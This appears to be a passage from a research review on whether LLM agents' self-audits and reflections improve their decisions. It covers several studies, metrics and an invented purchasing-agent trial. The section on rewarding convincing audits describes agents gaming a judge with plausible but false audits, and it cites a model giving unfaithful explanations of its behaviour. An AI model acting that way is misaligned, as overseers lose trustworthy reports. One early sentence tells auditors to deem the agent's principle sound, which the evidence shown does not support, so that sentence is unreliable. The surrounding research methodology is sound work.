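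Some switches were reasonable. In half of the scenarios, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was 18.1 points, but a recent failure might have meant that the tool was currently broken, which would be a good reason to try the other one. The smaller figure is therefore a better guide to how often the lessons caused clear errors.

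Lucky successes misled models less than unlucky failures did. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand reduced choices of the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other change reduced the rate to 3.1%. It used the same instructions after successes and failures and also invited the model to say if nothing needed to change, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Mistral Large 4's rate changed little, from 16.9% originally to 18.4% with the first change and 15.2% with the second.

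The models named a tool but never ran it, and each read a single lesson once. The study doesn't show how often working agents meet such situations or what happens as lessons accumulate. But it supports letting any auditor, as a precaution, conclude that the agent's principle was sound and should stay as it is.

### Training on graded reflections

Comparing several attempts at the same task is another way to avoid learning too much from one result. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made this part of an agent's training:

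1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and the training environment marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. The agent writes a short reflection on each attempt, naming the actions that decided the result.
3. It compares the reflections on successes with those on failures and writes a list of things to do and mistakes to avoid.
4. The training process uses this list to adjust how much credit or blame each step receives. For example, a step in a successful attempt gets more credit if the list makes the agent more likely to take it.

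The agent doesn't see the list when it works on tasks after training.

In one example, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. It succeeded in one attempt after first heating the mug in a microwave, and in its reflection it described the heating as preparation for cooling. An agent that learned from that attempt alone might have kept this useless step. The final list, based on three successes and five failures, did not include it.

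A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also grades each reflection from 0 to 3 on whether it identifies the actions that caused the outcome, fits the outcome, describes only what happened and gives usable advice. Training then makes the agent more likely to write reflections like those with high grades. The reflection about heating the mug received a 1.

Zheng and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, their method raised success on household tasks from 84.4% to 92.2% for the smallest model and from 88.3% to 92.2% for the largest. On WebShop's shopping tasks, success rose from 64.4% to 66.4% for the smallest model and from 74.2% to 82.8% for the largest. The WebShop test had only 128 tasks, so the smallest model's gain is only two or three more tasks completed.

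The study offers only limited evidence that the grading contributed to these gains. In one experiment, the researchers gave training on reflections no weight, and the smallest model eventually did worse on household tasks than it had with the usual weight. It also did worse with ten times the usual weight, which they attribute to the reflection training competing with learning the task itself.

This suggests that training on graded reflections can help. It doesn't show that grading them for causal correctness helps, because each grade combines four qualities and the researchers didn't try random grades or grades for clarity alone. The grader also only reads the record of the attempt, so it could misidentify the cause of a failure. A better test would remove the action named in a reflection as the cause, rerun the task and base the grade on the result.

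The evidence for comparing attempts is stronger. Replacing the list of advice with a standard solution lowered the smallest model's success rate on household tasks from 92.2% to 85.2%, and basing the list only on successful attempts lowered it to 88.3%. The full method took 17% more time per training step than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it adds no overhead once the agent is in use.

### Acting on what the agent knows

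Agents don't always follow a better rule when they receive one. Allouah's shopping agents kept their position bias after being told to ignore position, but Wang's poker agents made about half as many errors when told to apply their rule mechanically. This problem is easier to isolate in research on confidence, where researchers can compare how likely a model is to be right with how it acts.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models play a game rather than asking them how confident they were. A model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, and the aim was for the team to get as many correct answers as possible. A model that can use its own confidence should keep the questions it is likely to get right and pass the others to its teammate.

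Ackerman tested 17 models and model settings from 2024 and 2025 on four sets of questions, and knew from an earlier test which questions each model could answer. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length. The correlation between answering a question correctly in the earlier test and choosing to answer it was never higher than 0.3. For some models, the probabilities assigned to each possible answer were available, and when Ackerman used these to measure uncertainty, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

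These abilities rarely improved the team's results. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and its teammate 70%. Passing every question to the teammate would score 70%, and a model that used its confidence well should beat that. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the better player's solo score, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Most teams did substantially worse than the better player alone.

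Some models relied on bad principles. Several were more likely to pass a question to their teammate if the answer was numerical, although they were better than average at those questions. Others rarely used their teammate even when its record was perfect, a tendency that was strongest among OpenAI's models.

In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing them the earlier answer. To comply, a model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. An agent told only that its last purchase was wrong may likewise repeat it.

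Cao and colleagues found a similar gap between models' self-assessments and their behavior. They asked nine models to rate their chance of solving each of 100 problems beforehand and their confidence in the answer afterwards. Higher ratings generally went with more correct answers, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more. Length is only a rough measure of effort, but the models don't seem to have used low confidence as a reason to work harder.

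### Letting the harness act

Cao and colleagues then built a harness that uses the ratings to decide what happens next:

1. The model rates its chance of solving the problem before it starts.
2. It solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small statistical model, fitted to the ratings and results from the 100 earlier problems, decides whether to accept the answer or try again.
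4. If there is another attempt, the model sees its previous answers, ratings and reasons for doubt, but not its previous reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate session chooses one of the answers without seeing the ratings.

The researchers tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed all their checks for accuracy:

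| Questions | Number | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level science and mathematics | 668 | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| Programming | 388 | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| Problems with images | 803 | 36.1% | 41.1% |
| All | 1,859 | 48.3% | 56.9% |

The harness made an average of 2.4 attempts per question and raised the cost from 29 to 78 cents. Making four attempts at every question and having a model combine them cost $1.42 and was only 53.7% accurate.

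Most of the benefit came from questions the model was unsure about. The harness raised accuracy from 16% to 42% when the model's first answer had a low confidence rating, but accuracy fell from 67% to 64% when the rating was high. Accuracy also fell slightly on the easiest programming problems, from 95.4% to 94.7%. These drops are small and might be due to chance, but we would also expect them if further attempts sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

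It is less clear how much the model's confidence contributed to the gains. In a separate test on 100 questions, the full harness scored 47.0%. A version that made the same average number of attempts, but chose at random when to retry, scored 45.7%, or about one question fewer. The test is too small to rule out a larger benefit from confidence, but most of the improvement may have come from making several attempts and choosing among them.

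In the same test, the model scored 40.0% when it could read all of its previous reasoning before trying again, compared with 44.0% for a single attempt. This is weak evidence that agents reviewing a decision with their original argument in view may be more likely to repeat the argument than to find the mistake, as some Reflexion agents did with their stored lessons.

These experiments used questions with correct answers, and Cao and colleagues have not yet tested the harness on agents. Low confidence also gives much less guidance than a principle audit, because a harness can use it to decide when to try again but not to identify the rule that needs to change.

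One of Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests that a judgement is more useful when the harness enforces it. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite the record at the points where a Director would have asked for a revision, without saying that anything was wrong. Success rose only a little, but it rose much more when GPT-5.1 explicitly rejected the proposed action and the harness sent it back.

A manager who knows about the position bias could have the harness reject any order when a cheaper suitable offer is on the list. The purchase would no longer depend on whether the agent remembers the rule or agrees with it. This works only for rules that a program can check. If she wants the agent to weigh price against how urgently someone needs the paper, she has to rely on its judgement, and even an accurate audit may not change what it buys.

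## Which measurements would show that audits improve behaviour

Suppose an auditor reports that the purchasing agent favours offers at the top of the list, and over the next month the agent buys the cheapest offer more often. The audit may have caused the change, but the supplier may also have started listing cheaper offers first, or a general reminder to be careful might have worked just as well. To find out, the manager needs to measure the purchases themselves and compare them with those of agents that received something other than an audit.

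### Three families of measures

Researchers can measure whether an audit names the right causes, whether it helps someone predict the agent's decisions, or whether the decisions improve afterwards.

To measure accuracy, they compare the set of causes that the audit names, $N$, with the set that changed decisions in counterfactual tests, $D$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|N \cap D|}{|N|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N \cap D|}{|D|}$$

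Suppose tests show that price and list position both affect purchases. If the agent says "I pick the cheapest", it names only price, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2. An audit that listed every feature of every offer as an influence would have perfect recall but poor precision, so researchers should report both. Recall also depends on what they test, because an untested influence can't appear in $D$.

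To measure the gain in prediction, a reader estimates the probability that the agent will buy the cheapest offer, first without the audit ($q_i$) and then with it ($p_i$). Counterfactual simulatability belongs to this family. If $y_i$ is 1 when the agent buys the cheapest offer and 0 when it doesn't, then over $n$ new decisions

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ (q_i - y_i)^2 - (p_i - y_i)^2 \right]$$

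Each squared term is a penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and what happened. In the invented test of list order, the agent bought the cheapest offer 92% of the time when it came first and 58% when it came last. A reader who knows only the overall rate forecasts 75% every time and has an average penalty of 0.188. A reader who knows the rate for each position forecasts 92% or 58%, and the average penalty falls to 0.159. Counting right and wrong guesses would not show this gain, because both readers would always guess "the cheapest" and be right 75% of the time.

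To measure decision quality, researchers need an outside standard, such as the manager's instruction to buy the cheapest suitable offer, and *held-out* tasks, which played no part in the audit. If $Q$ is the share of those tasks on which the agent meets the standard, then

$$\text{effect} = Q_{\text{audit}} - Q_{\text{control}}$$

The manager might prefer to measure $Q$ in dollars, since paying $36 for a $31 box is a smaller mistake than paying $42.

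### Why accuracy and prediction can't replace decision quality

An agent can read an accurate audit and keep buying as it did before. Ji and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a signal about a system's own activity is valid from whether a control policy turns it into a useful action. An audit can predict the agent's mistakes perfectly while the agent keeps making them, so its predictive accuracy doesn't show that behaviour has improved.

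An accurate audit can look inaccurate if the agent changes its behaviour in response. Suppose the agent reads in an audit that it buys the cheapest offer only 58% of the time when that offer comes last, and then raises the rate to 90%. A reader who still forecasts 58% has an average penalty of 0.19 on these requests, while one who never saw the audit and forecasts 75% has a penalty of 0.11. Researchers should therefore test accuracy and prediction on the agent as it was before the audit, and decision quality on the agent afterwards.

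An agent can also make better decisions after a wrong diagnosis, as the Reflexion agent did when it misidentified its mistake but remembered where the lamp was.

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured diagnosis and later behaviour separately. They collected 1,821 records of agents working on six kinds of task, including household games and web shopping. Two language models labelled the main failures in each record, and a human expert resolved their disagreements. The researchers then asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 whether each record showed room for improvement, where the failure occurred and what kind of failure it was. Both models judged correctly whether there was room for improvement about 94% of the time. When told the correct location, Qwen named the right kind of failure 45% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 56% of the time. Each model answered all three questions correctly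 for fewer than 30% of records.

To test later behaviour, the researchers gave an agent a record containing one failure, sometimes followed by records without that kind of failure. The agent then took over another attempt just before the same kind of failure would occur. The *failure avoidance rate* is the share of cases in which the agent avoided the failure.

Only fully correct reflections were strongly associated with a higher avoidance rate. This suggests that a partly correct diagnosis may have little value, but it doesn't prove that correct diagnoses changed behaviour, because mistakes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid. The labels also come from reading the records, not from changing the suspected step and rerunning the task. A trial can address both problems by using counterfactual tests to establish the cause and then randomly choosing which agents learn it.

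### A trial with the purchasing agent

The trial below is invented, as are its results. Researchers randomly divide 2,000 purchase requests into five groups, or arms, of 400. Every request comes with four suitable offers, and the cheapest is last in the list. The agent starts each request in a new session and reads a record of 20 of its past purchases. What happens next depends on the arm:

| Arm | Before the agent buys | Bought the cheapest | Difference from control, in points (95% interval) |
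|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | Nothing more | 58% | −3 (−10 to 4) |
| Matched reflection control | It writes 150 words on good purchasing, without examining how it chose | 61% | – |
| Self-audit | It writes 150 words on the principle behind its purchases and whether it was right | 66% | +5 (−2 to 12) |
| False cause | It reads a 150-word audit that blames a preference for famous brands | 60% | −1 (−8 to 6) |
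| True cause | It reads a 150-word audit that blames a preference for the top of the list | 74% | +13 (7 to 19) |

Earlier counterfactual tests showed that list position affects the agent's purchases and brand doesn't. The researchers take each purchase from the transaction log, which avoids the errors of using a program to extract decisions from free text.

The standard error of the difference between two arms with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ tasks each is

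$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the self-audit and the control, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34 + 0.61 \times 0.39}{400}} \approx 0.034$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 5-point difference, from about −2 to 12 points. The self-audit may have helped considerably or hurt slightly, so this result is inconclusive.

The agent scores 8 points higher with the self-audit than with no audit, with an interval of about 1 to 15. Without the matched control, the researchers would probably have reported this as a success, but the agent may have gained some of those points just by writing about purchasing before it bought anything.

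A larger trial could settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2244 + 0.2379)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}450 \text{ tasks}$$

where 0.2244 and 0.2379 are the values of $p(1-p)$ for the two arms. With 400 tasks per arm, the chance is only about 31%.

The true cause beats the control, a general reflection, by 13 points, and the interval for that difference is well above zero. But the agent reads the true cause and writes the reflection itself, which could also affect the result. The false cause is a better control because the agent reads both audits, and they have the same length and tone. The true cause beats it by 14 points, with an interval of about 8 to 20. A diagnosis therefore has to be correct, not just confident, to help this agent.

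The true cause also beats the self-audit by 8 points, with an interval of about 2 to 14. One explanation is that many self-audits name the wrong cause. Suppose audits that name list position work as well as the true-cause text, and all others work no better than the control. If $s$ is the share that name list position, then

$$0.61 + 0.13s = 0.66$$

so $s$ is about 0.38. The researchers can compare this with the actual share by reading the 400 self-audits. If 80% name list position, the agent usually finds the cause, but its own account of it must be less persuasive or less clear than the researchers' version.

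In this trial, knowing the cause helps, but the researchers have not shown that the self-audit supplies it.

### Further controls

The audit must not contain the answer. If the true-cause text also included advice to compare every price, the improvement might come from that advice rather than the diagnosis. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) dealt with a similar problem by removing answer labels and descriptions from agents' reflections before the agents retried the questions.

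All the arms that involve text should use about the same amount of it, measured in tokens, because extra text can change a decision regardless of its content. A fair comparison must also count the computation used by the audit's reruns. Another arm could use the same amount of computation to attempt each purchase several times and choose among the attempts. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on confidence, retrying at random scored almost as well as retrying when the model was unsure, so this simple method may be hard to beat.

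Because agents sample their outputs, researchers should also run each request several times. But five runs of one request tell them less than one run of five different requests. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same request, then $m$ runs of each of $n$ requests are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

separate requests. With 400 requests, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 runs are worth about 667 requests. Treating them as 2,000 would make the interval far too narrow.

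Using the same requests in every arm can help more. Suppose the self-audit and the control handle the same 400 requests and get different results on 60 of them, with the self-audit right on 40 and the control right on the other 20. The difference is still 5 points, but the interval is now about 1 to 9 points, because requests that both arms get right or wrong no longer add noise.

In another arm, a different model would read the same purchase records and write the audit. If its audit improves purchases as much as the agent's own, the manager has no reason to prefer a self-audit.

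The trial also needs requests on which the old principle was right, because an agent that learns it favours the top of the list might start to avoid the top. Suppose the rate at which it chooses the cheapest offer rises from 58% to 74% when that offer is last, but falls from 92% to 80% when that offer is first. If the two orders are equally common, the overall rate rises only from 75% to 77%. This could realistically happen, because Huang and colleagues found that agents' lessons often failed to generalise and could harm their performance in other contexts.

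Finally, researchers should test the agent later without the audit in its context. An unchanged model will probably return to its earlier behaviour without it, so the manager would have to keep supplying the audit or have the harness enforce the new rule. An agent with a memory may keep the lesson for a while, although the agents in *BenchTrace* forgot early lessons as they worked through more records. Placing other tasks between the audit and the test would show how quickly an agent forgets.

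### Existing trials that come close

No published trial seems to have compared a principle audit with a matched reflection control, but several studies make related comparisons. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt a problem and then write two to five bullet points about what had gone wrong or right. They placed these points before the original question and measured the probability the model gave each word of a new answer. They then trained the model towards those probabilities when it saw the question alone, and tested it without having it write a reflection.

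In one comparison, the researchers gave the model only the outcome of its attempt instead of a reflection. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the model scored 73.3% with the full method, 67.2% with the outcome alone and 65.8% with no reflections. Most of the gain therefore came from the reflection rather than from learning whether the attempt had succeeded. A control using general reflections of the same length would have shown whether they could produce the same gain. The score fell to 70.0% when the model wrote more than ten points in its reflection.

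These reflections are about how to solve particular problems, so the result doesn't show that auditing a decision principle works. A reflection may also help by containing part of the solution, even if it doesn't explain the mistake. The competition has only 30 problems, and the difference between the full method and the outcome alone is about two problems. The pattern was similar on WebShop's shopping tasks, though, where the model scored 64.7% with the full method, 56.8% with the outcome alone and 54.2% with no reflections.

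*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses several controls to study why agents built on small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. One remedy replaces the failed call in the transcript with a short diagnosis. A version that says only that the first attempt failed showed that the diagnosis wasn't responsible for the reduction in repeats. The agent may still need a diagnosis to work out what to try instead. Another control, neutral text of the same length as the error message, ruled out length as the explanation for the main effect.

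Other comparisons change too much at once or measure too little. Dixit and colleagues had one version of an agent quote the failed step and state the root cause itself, while another received a list of failed steps from a program. This resembles comparing the self-audit with the true cause, but a failed step isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) compares reflection by fixed rules with reflection by a language model in the same harness. The agent extracted 165 records with the rules and 168 with the language model, but these counts don't show how many were correct.

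### Why auditing only failures is misleading

Many reflection systems write a lesson only after a failure and then count how many of the failed tasks succeed on the next attempt. A second attempt will often succeed even if the lesson does nothing, because chance contributed to some of the failures. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 58% chance of buying the cheapest offer on every request, and an audit has no effect at all. On 400 requests, it fails 168 times. If an auditor writes an audit for each failure and reruns the request, about 97 of the 168 will now succeed:

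$$168 \times 0.58 \approx 97$$

The success rate on the audited requests has risen from 0% to 58%. But if she also reran the 232 requests that had succeeded, about 97 (232 × 0.42) would fail. That matches the number of audited requests that now succeed, so the overall rate would still be 58%.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so fewer failures would turn into successes without an audit, but the count would still exaggerate the audit's effect. The auditor can avoid this by auditing a random sample of all decisions. If she can audit only failures, she can randomly assign half to an audit and half to a matched reflection, then compare the two groups. Shinn and colleagues used a simpler version of this check when they compared Reflexion with an agent that retried without writing lessons.

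Researchers can make a similar mistake when interpreting repeated failures. If most failures on a task are of one kind, an agent will often fail the same way twice by chance. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) therefore compares how often models repeat a kind of failure after reflecting with the rate expected if each failure were drawn at random from the observed mix.

### Why rewarding convincing audits can spoil the measure

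Having a model judge whether an audit looks good takes far fewer resources than rerunning hundreds of purchases. This can work as long as nobody is training the agent to raise the judge's ratings. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 500 reflections for helpfulness, and the ratings correlated at 0.72 with the improvement on the next attempt.

Once training rewards high ratings, a model can get them by writing audits that look specific and well supported, whether or not they are true. The result might resemble the smaller model in Karvonen and colleagues' study. After training to explain its behaviour, that model cited the user's opinion almost as often when the opinion had made no difference as when it had changed the answer. A judge who read only the explanations would have had little chance of telling these cases apart.

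Automatic scores have the same weakness. Dixit and colleagues measured the repetition rate of stored lessons, which an agent could lower by rewording the same wrong lesson. An agent could also learn to blame list position in every audit if most test cases contained a position bias. Its precision would then stay high until researchers tested the agent on requests where position had no effect.

Rewarding an audit only for better purchases has a different problem. The agent might learn to end every audit with "compare all the prices before you order". That advice could improve later purchases regardless of what caused the earlier ones, so the reward would rise while the causes stated in its audits became meaningless.

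Researchers who train on audits should keep some counterfactual tests that never affect the reward. If the judge's ratings rise but accuracy on those tests doesn't, the training has only made the audits look better.

### What MIRROR measures

*MIRROR* (Jason Wang, 2026) is one of the broadest tests of whether models know their limits and act on them. It tests 16 models from eight developers at four levels: estimating their accuracy in a single subject, applying that knowledge to tasks that implicitly require the same skill, predicting their performance on tasks that combine two subjects, and acting on what they know about themselves.

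The most relevant experiment is at the last level. Each of its 597 tasks has two parts that draw on different subjects. For each part, the model can answer, use a tool or pass the work to someone else. Wang used earlier test results to identify each model's weak subjects, and then measured

$$\text{confident failure rate} = \frac{\text{weak-subject parts the model answered alone and got wrong}}{\text{all weak-subject parts}}$$

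The main analysis used the 297 tasks that were the same for every model. The average rates across the 16 models were:

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about itself | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| It also receives an instruction on how to use them | 51.4% |
| A program enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

The first two rows are the closest MIRROR comes to a trial of audits. They compare decisions made with and without accurate information about the model, and the information made no significant difference. This supports the argument that measuring accuracy can't replace measuring decisions. But a subject score shows how often a model fails, not which principle leads it to answer when it should ask for help. The true-cause audit in the invented trial does identify that principle, so the two results could both hold.

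The instruction helped, but this comparison has no matched control, so a general reminder to be cautious, without any scores, might have had the same effect.

The fall to 14.3% overstates the benefit. A part counts as a failure only if the model answers it alone, so a program that sends weak subjects elsewhere will lower the rate almost automatically. A manager cares whether the work gets done correctly. Wang estimated this in a separate analysis, using people and tools that were right only 50.2% of the time on the parts they received. Overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a real but much smaller benefit. The model would have correctly handled about 39% of the tasks that the program passed to others.

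The size of the reduction is also uncertain. It is 76% in the main text but 62% in a table that compares MIRROR with other benchmarks. Many responses were missing because of technical errors, and counting the missing responses as failures lowers the reduction to about 56%.

A more basic problem is that one of MIRROR's measures of self-knowledge doesn't show overconfidence, although Wang interprets it that way. The "MIRROR gap" is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers and its accuracy when it simply answers, averaged over subjects. Wang notes that the gap is positive for every model, but an absolute difference can never be negative, and two accuracy rates don't show how confident the model was. The tests that combine two subjects give better evidence of overconfidence, because every model had an average confidence above 73% on them, while accuracy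 was below 54%.

MIRROR covers decision quality and part of prediction. Its models forecast whether they will be right, but not which option they will choose, and the forecasts aren't based on an audit. MIRROR doesn't cover the accuracy of the causes models name for their decisions, because it never prompts them to explain those decisions.

### The criteria for agentic cognitive depth

One proposal would test agents more broadly. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, argue that two agents with the same success rate can fail for different reasons, and that a single score hides this. They would give each agent five scores between 0 and 1:

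- **Context sensitivity:** whether it responds to relevant changes in the input and ignores irrelevant ones.
- **Temporal continuity:** whether it keeps track of facts and commitments over a long task.
- **Multimodal coordination:** whether it combines information from different tools or media.
- **Adaptive interaction:** whether it changes strategy after feedback.
- **Metacognitive monitoring:** whether it tracks its own reliability and uses this to guide its work.

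Researchers would measure these with counterfactual tests. To test context sensitivity, they might reverse the list of offers, which shouldn't matter to an agent looking for the cheapest. The purchasing agent would do badly on this test. To test adaptive interaction, they might insert different kinds of error into a tool's results and check whether the agent responds differently to each.

The proposal therefore supplies only half of what researchers need to measure an audit's accuracy, because it includes no comparison between the results and a cause that the agent or an auditor has named. An agent could score well on all five criteria and still give false reasons for its decisions.

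Metacognitive monitoring includes an agent's predictions about its own performance on held-out tasks, so it partly covers the prediction family. The scores for adaptation and context sensitivity measure aspects of good decision-making, but the proposal doesn't compare agents with and without an audit. Researchers could add that comparison by measuring all five scores in each arm of a trial. They might find, for example, that an audit makes the agent less sensitive to list order but worse at responding to new instructions.

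Upreti and colleagues present no experimental results. Their profiles are illustrative estimates, and they leave the scoring thresholds and the benchmark to future work. They predict that agents with similar success rates will have different profiles, and that those differences will predict which failures occur in use. If either prediction fails, the five scores in a profile would add little to a success rate.
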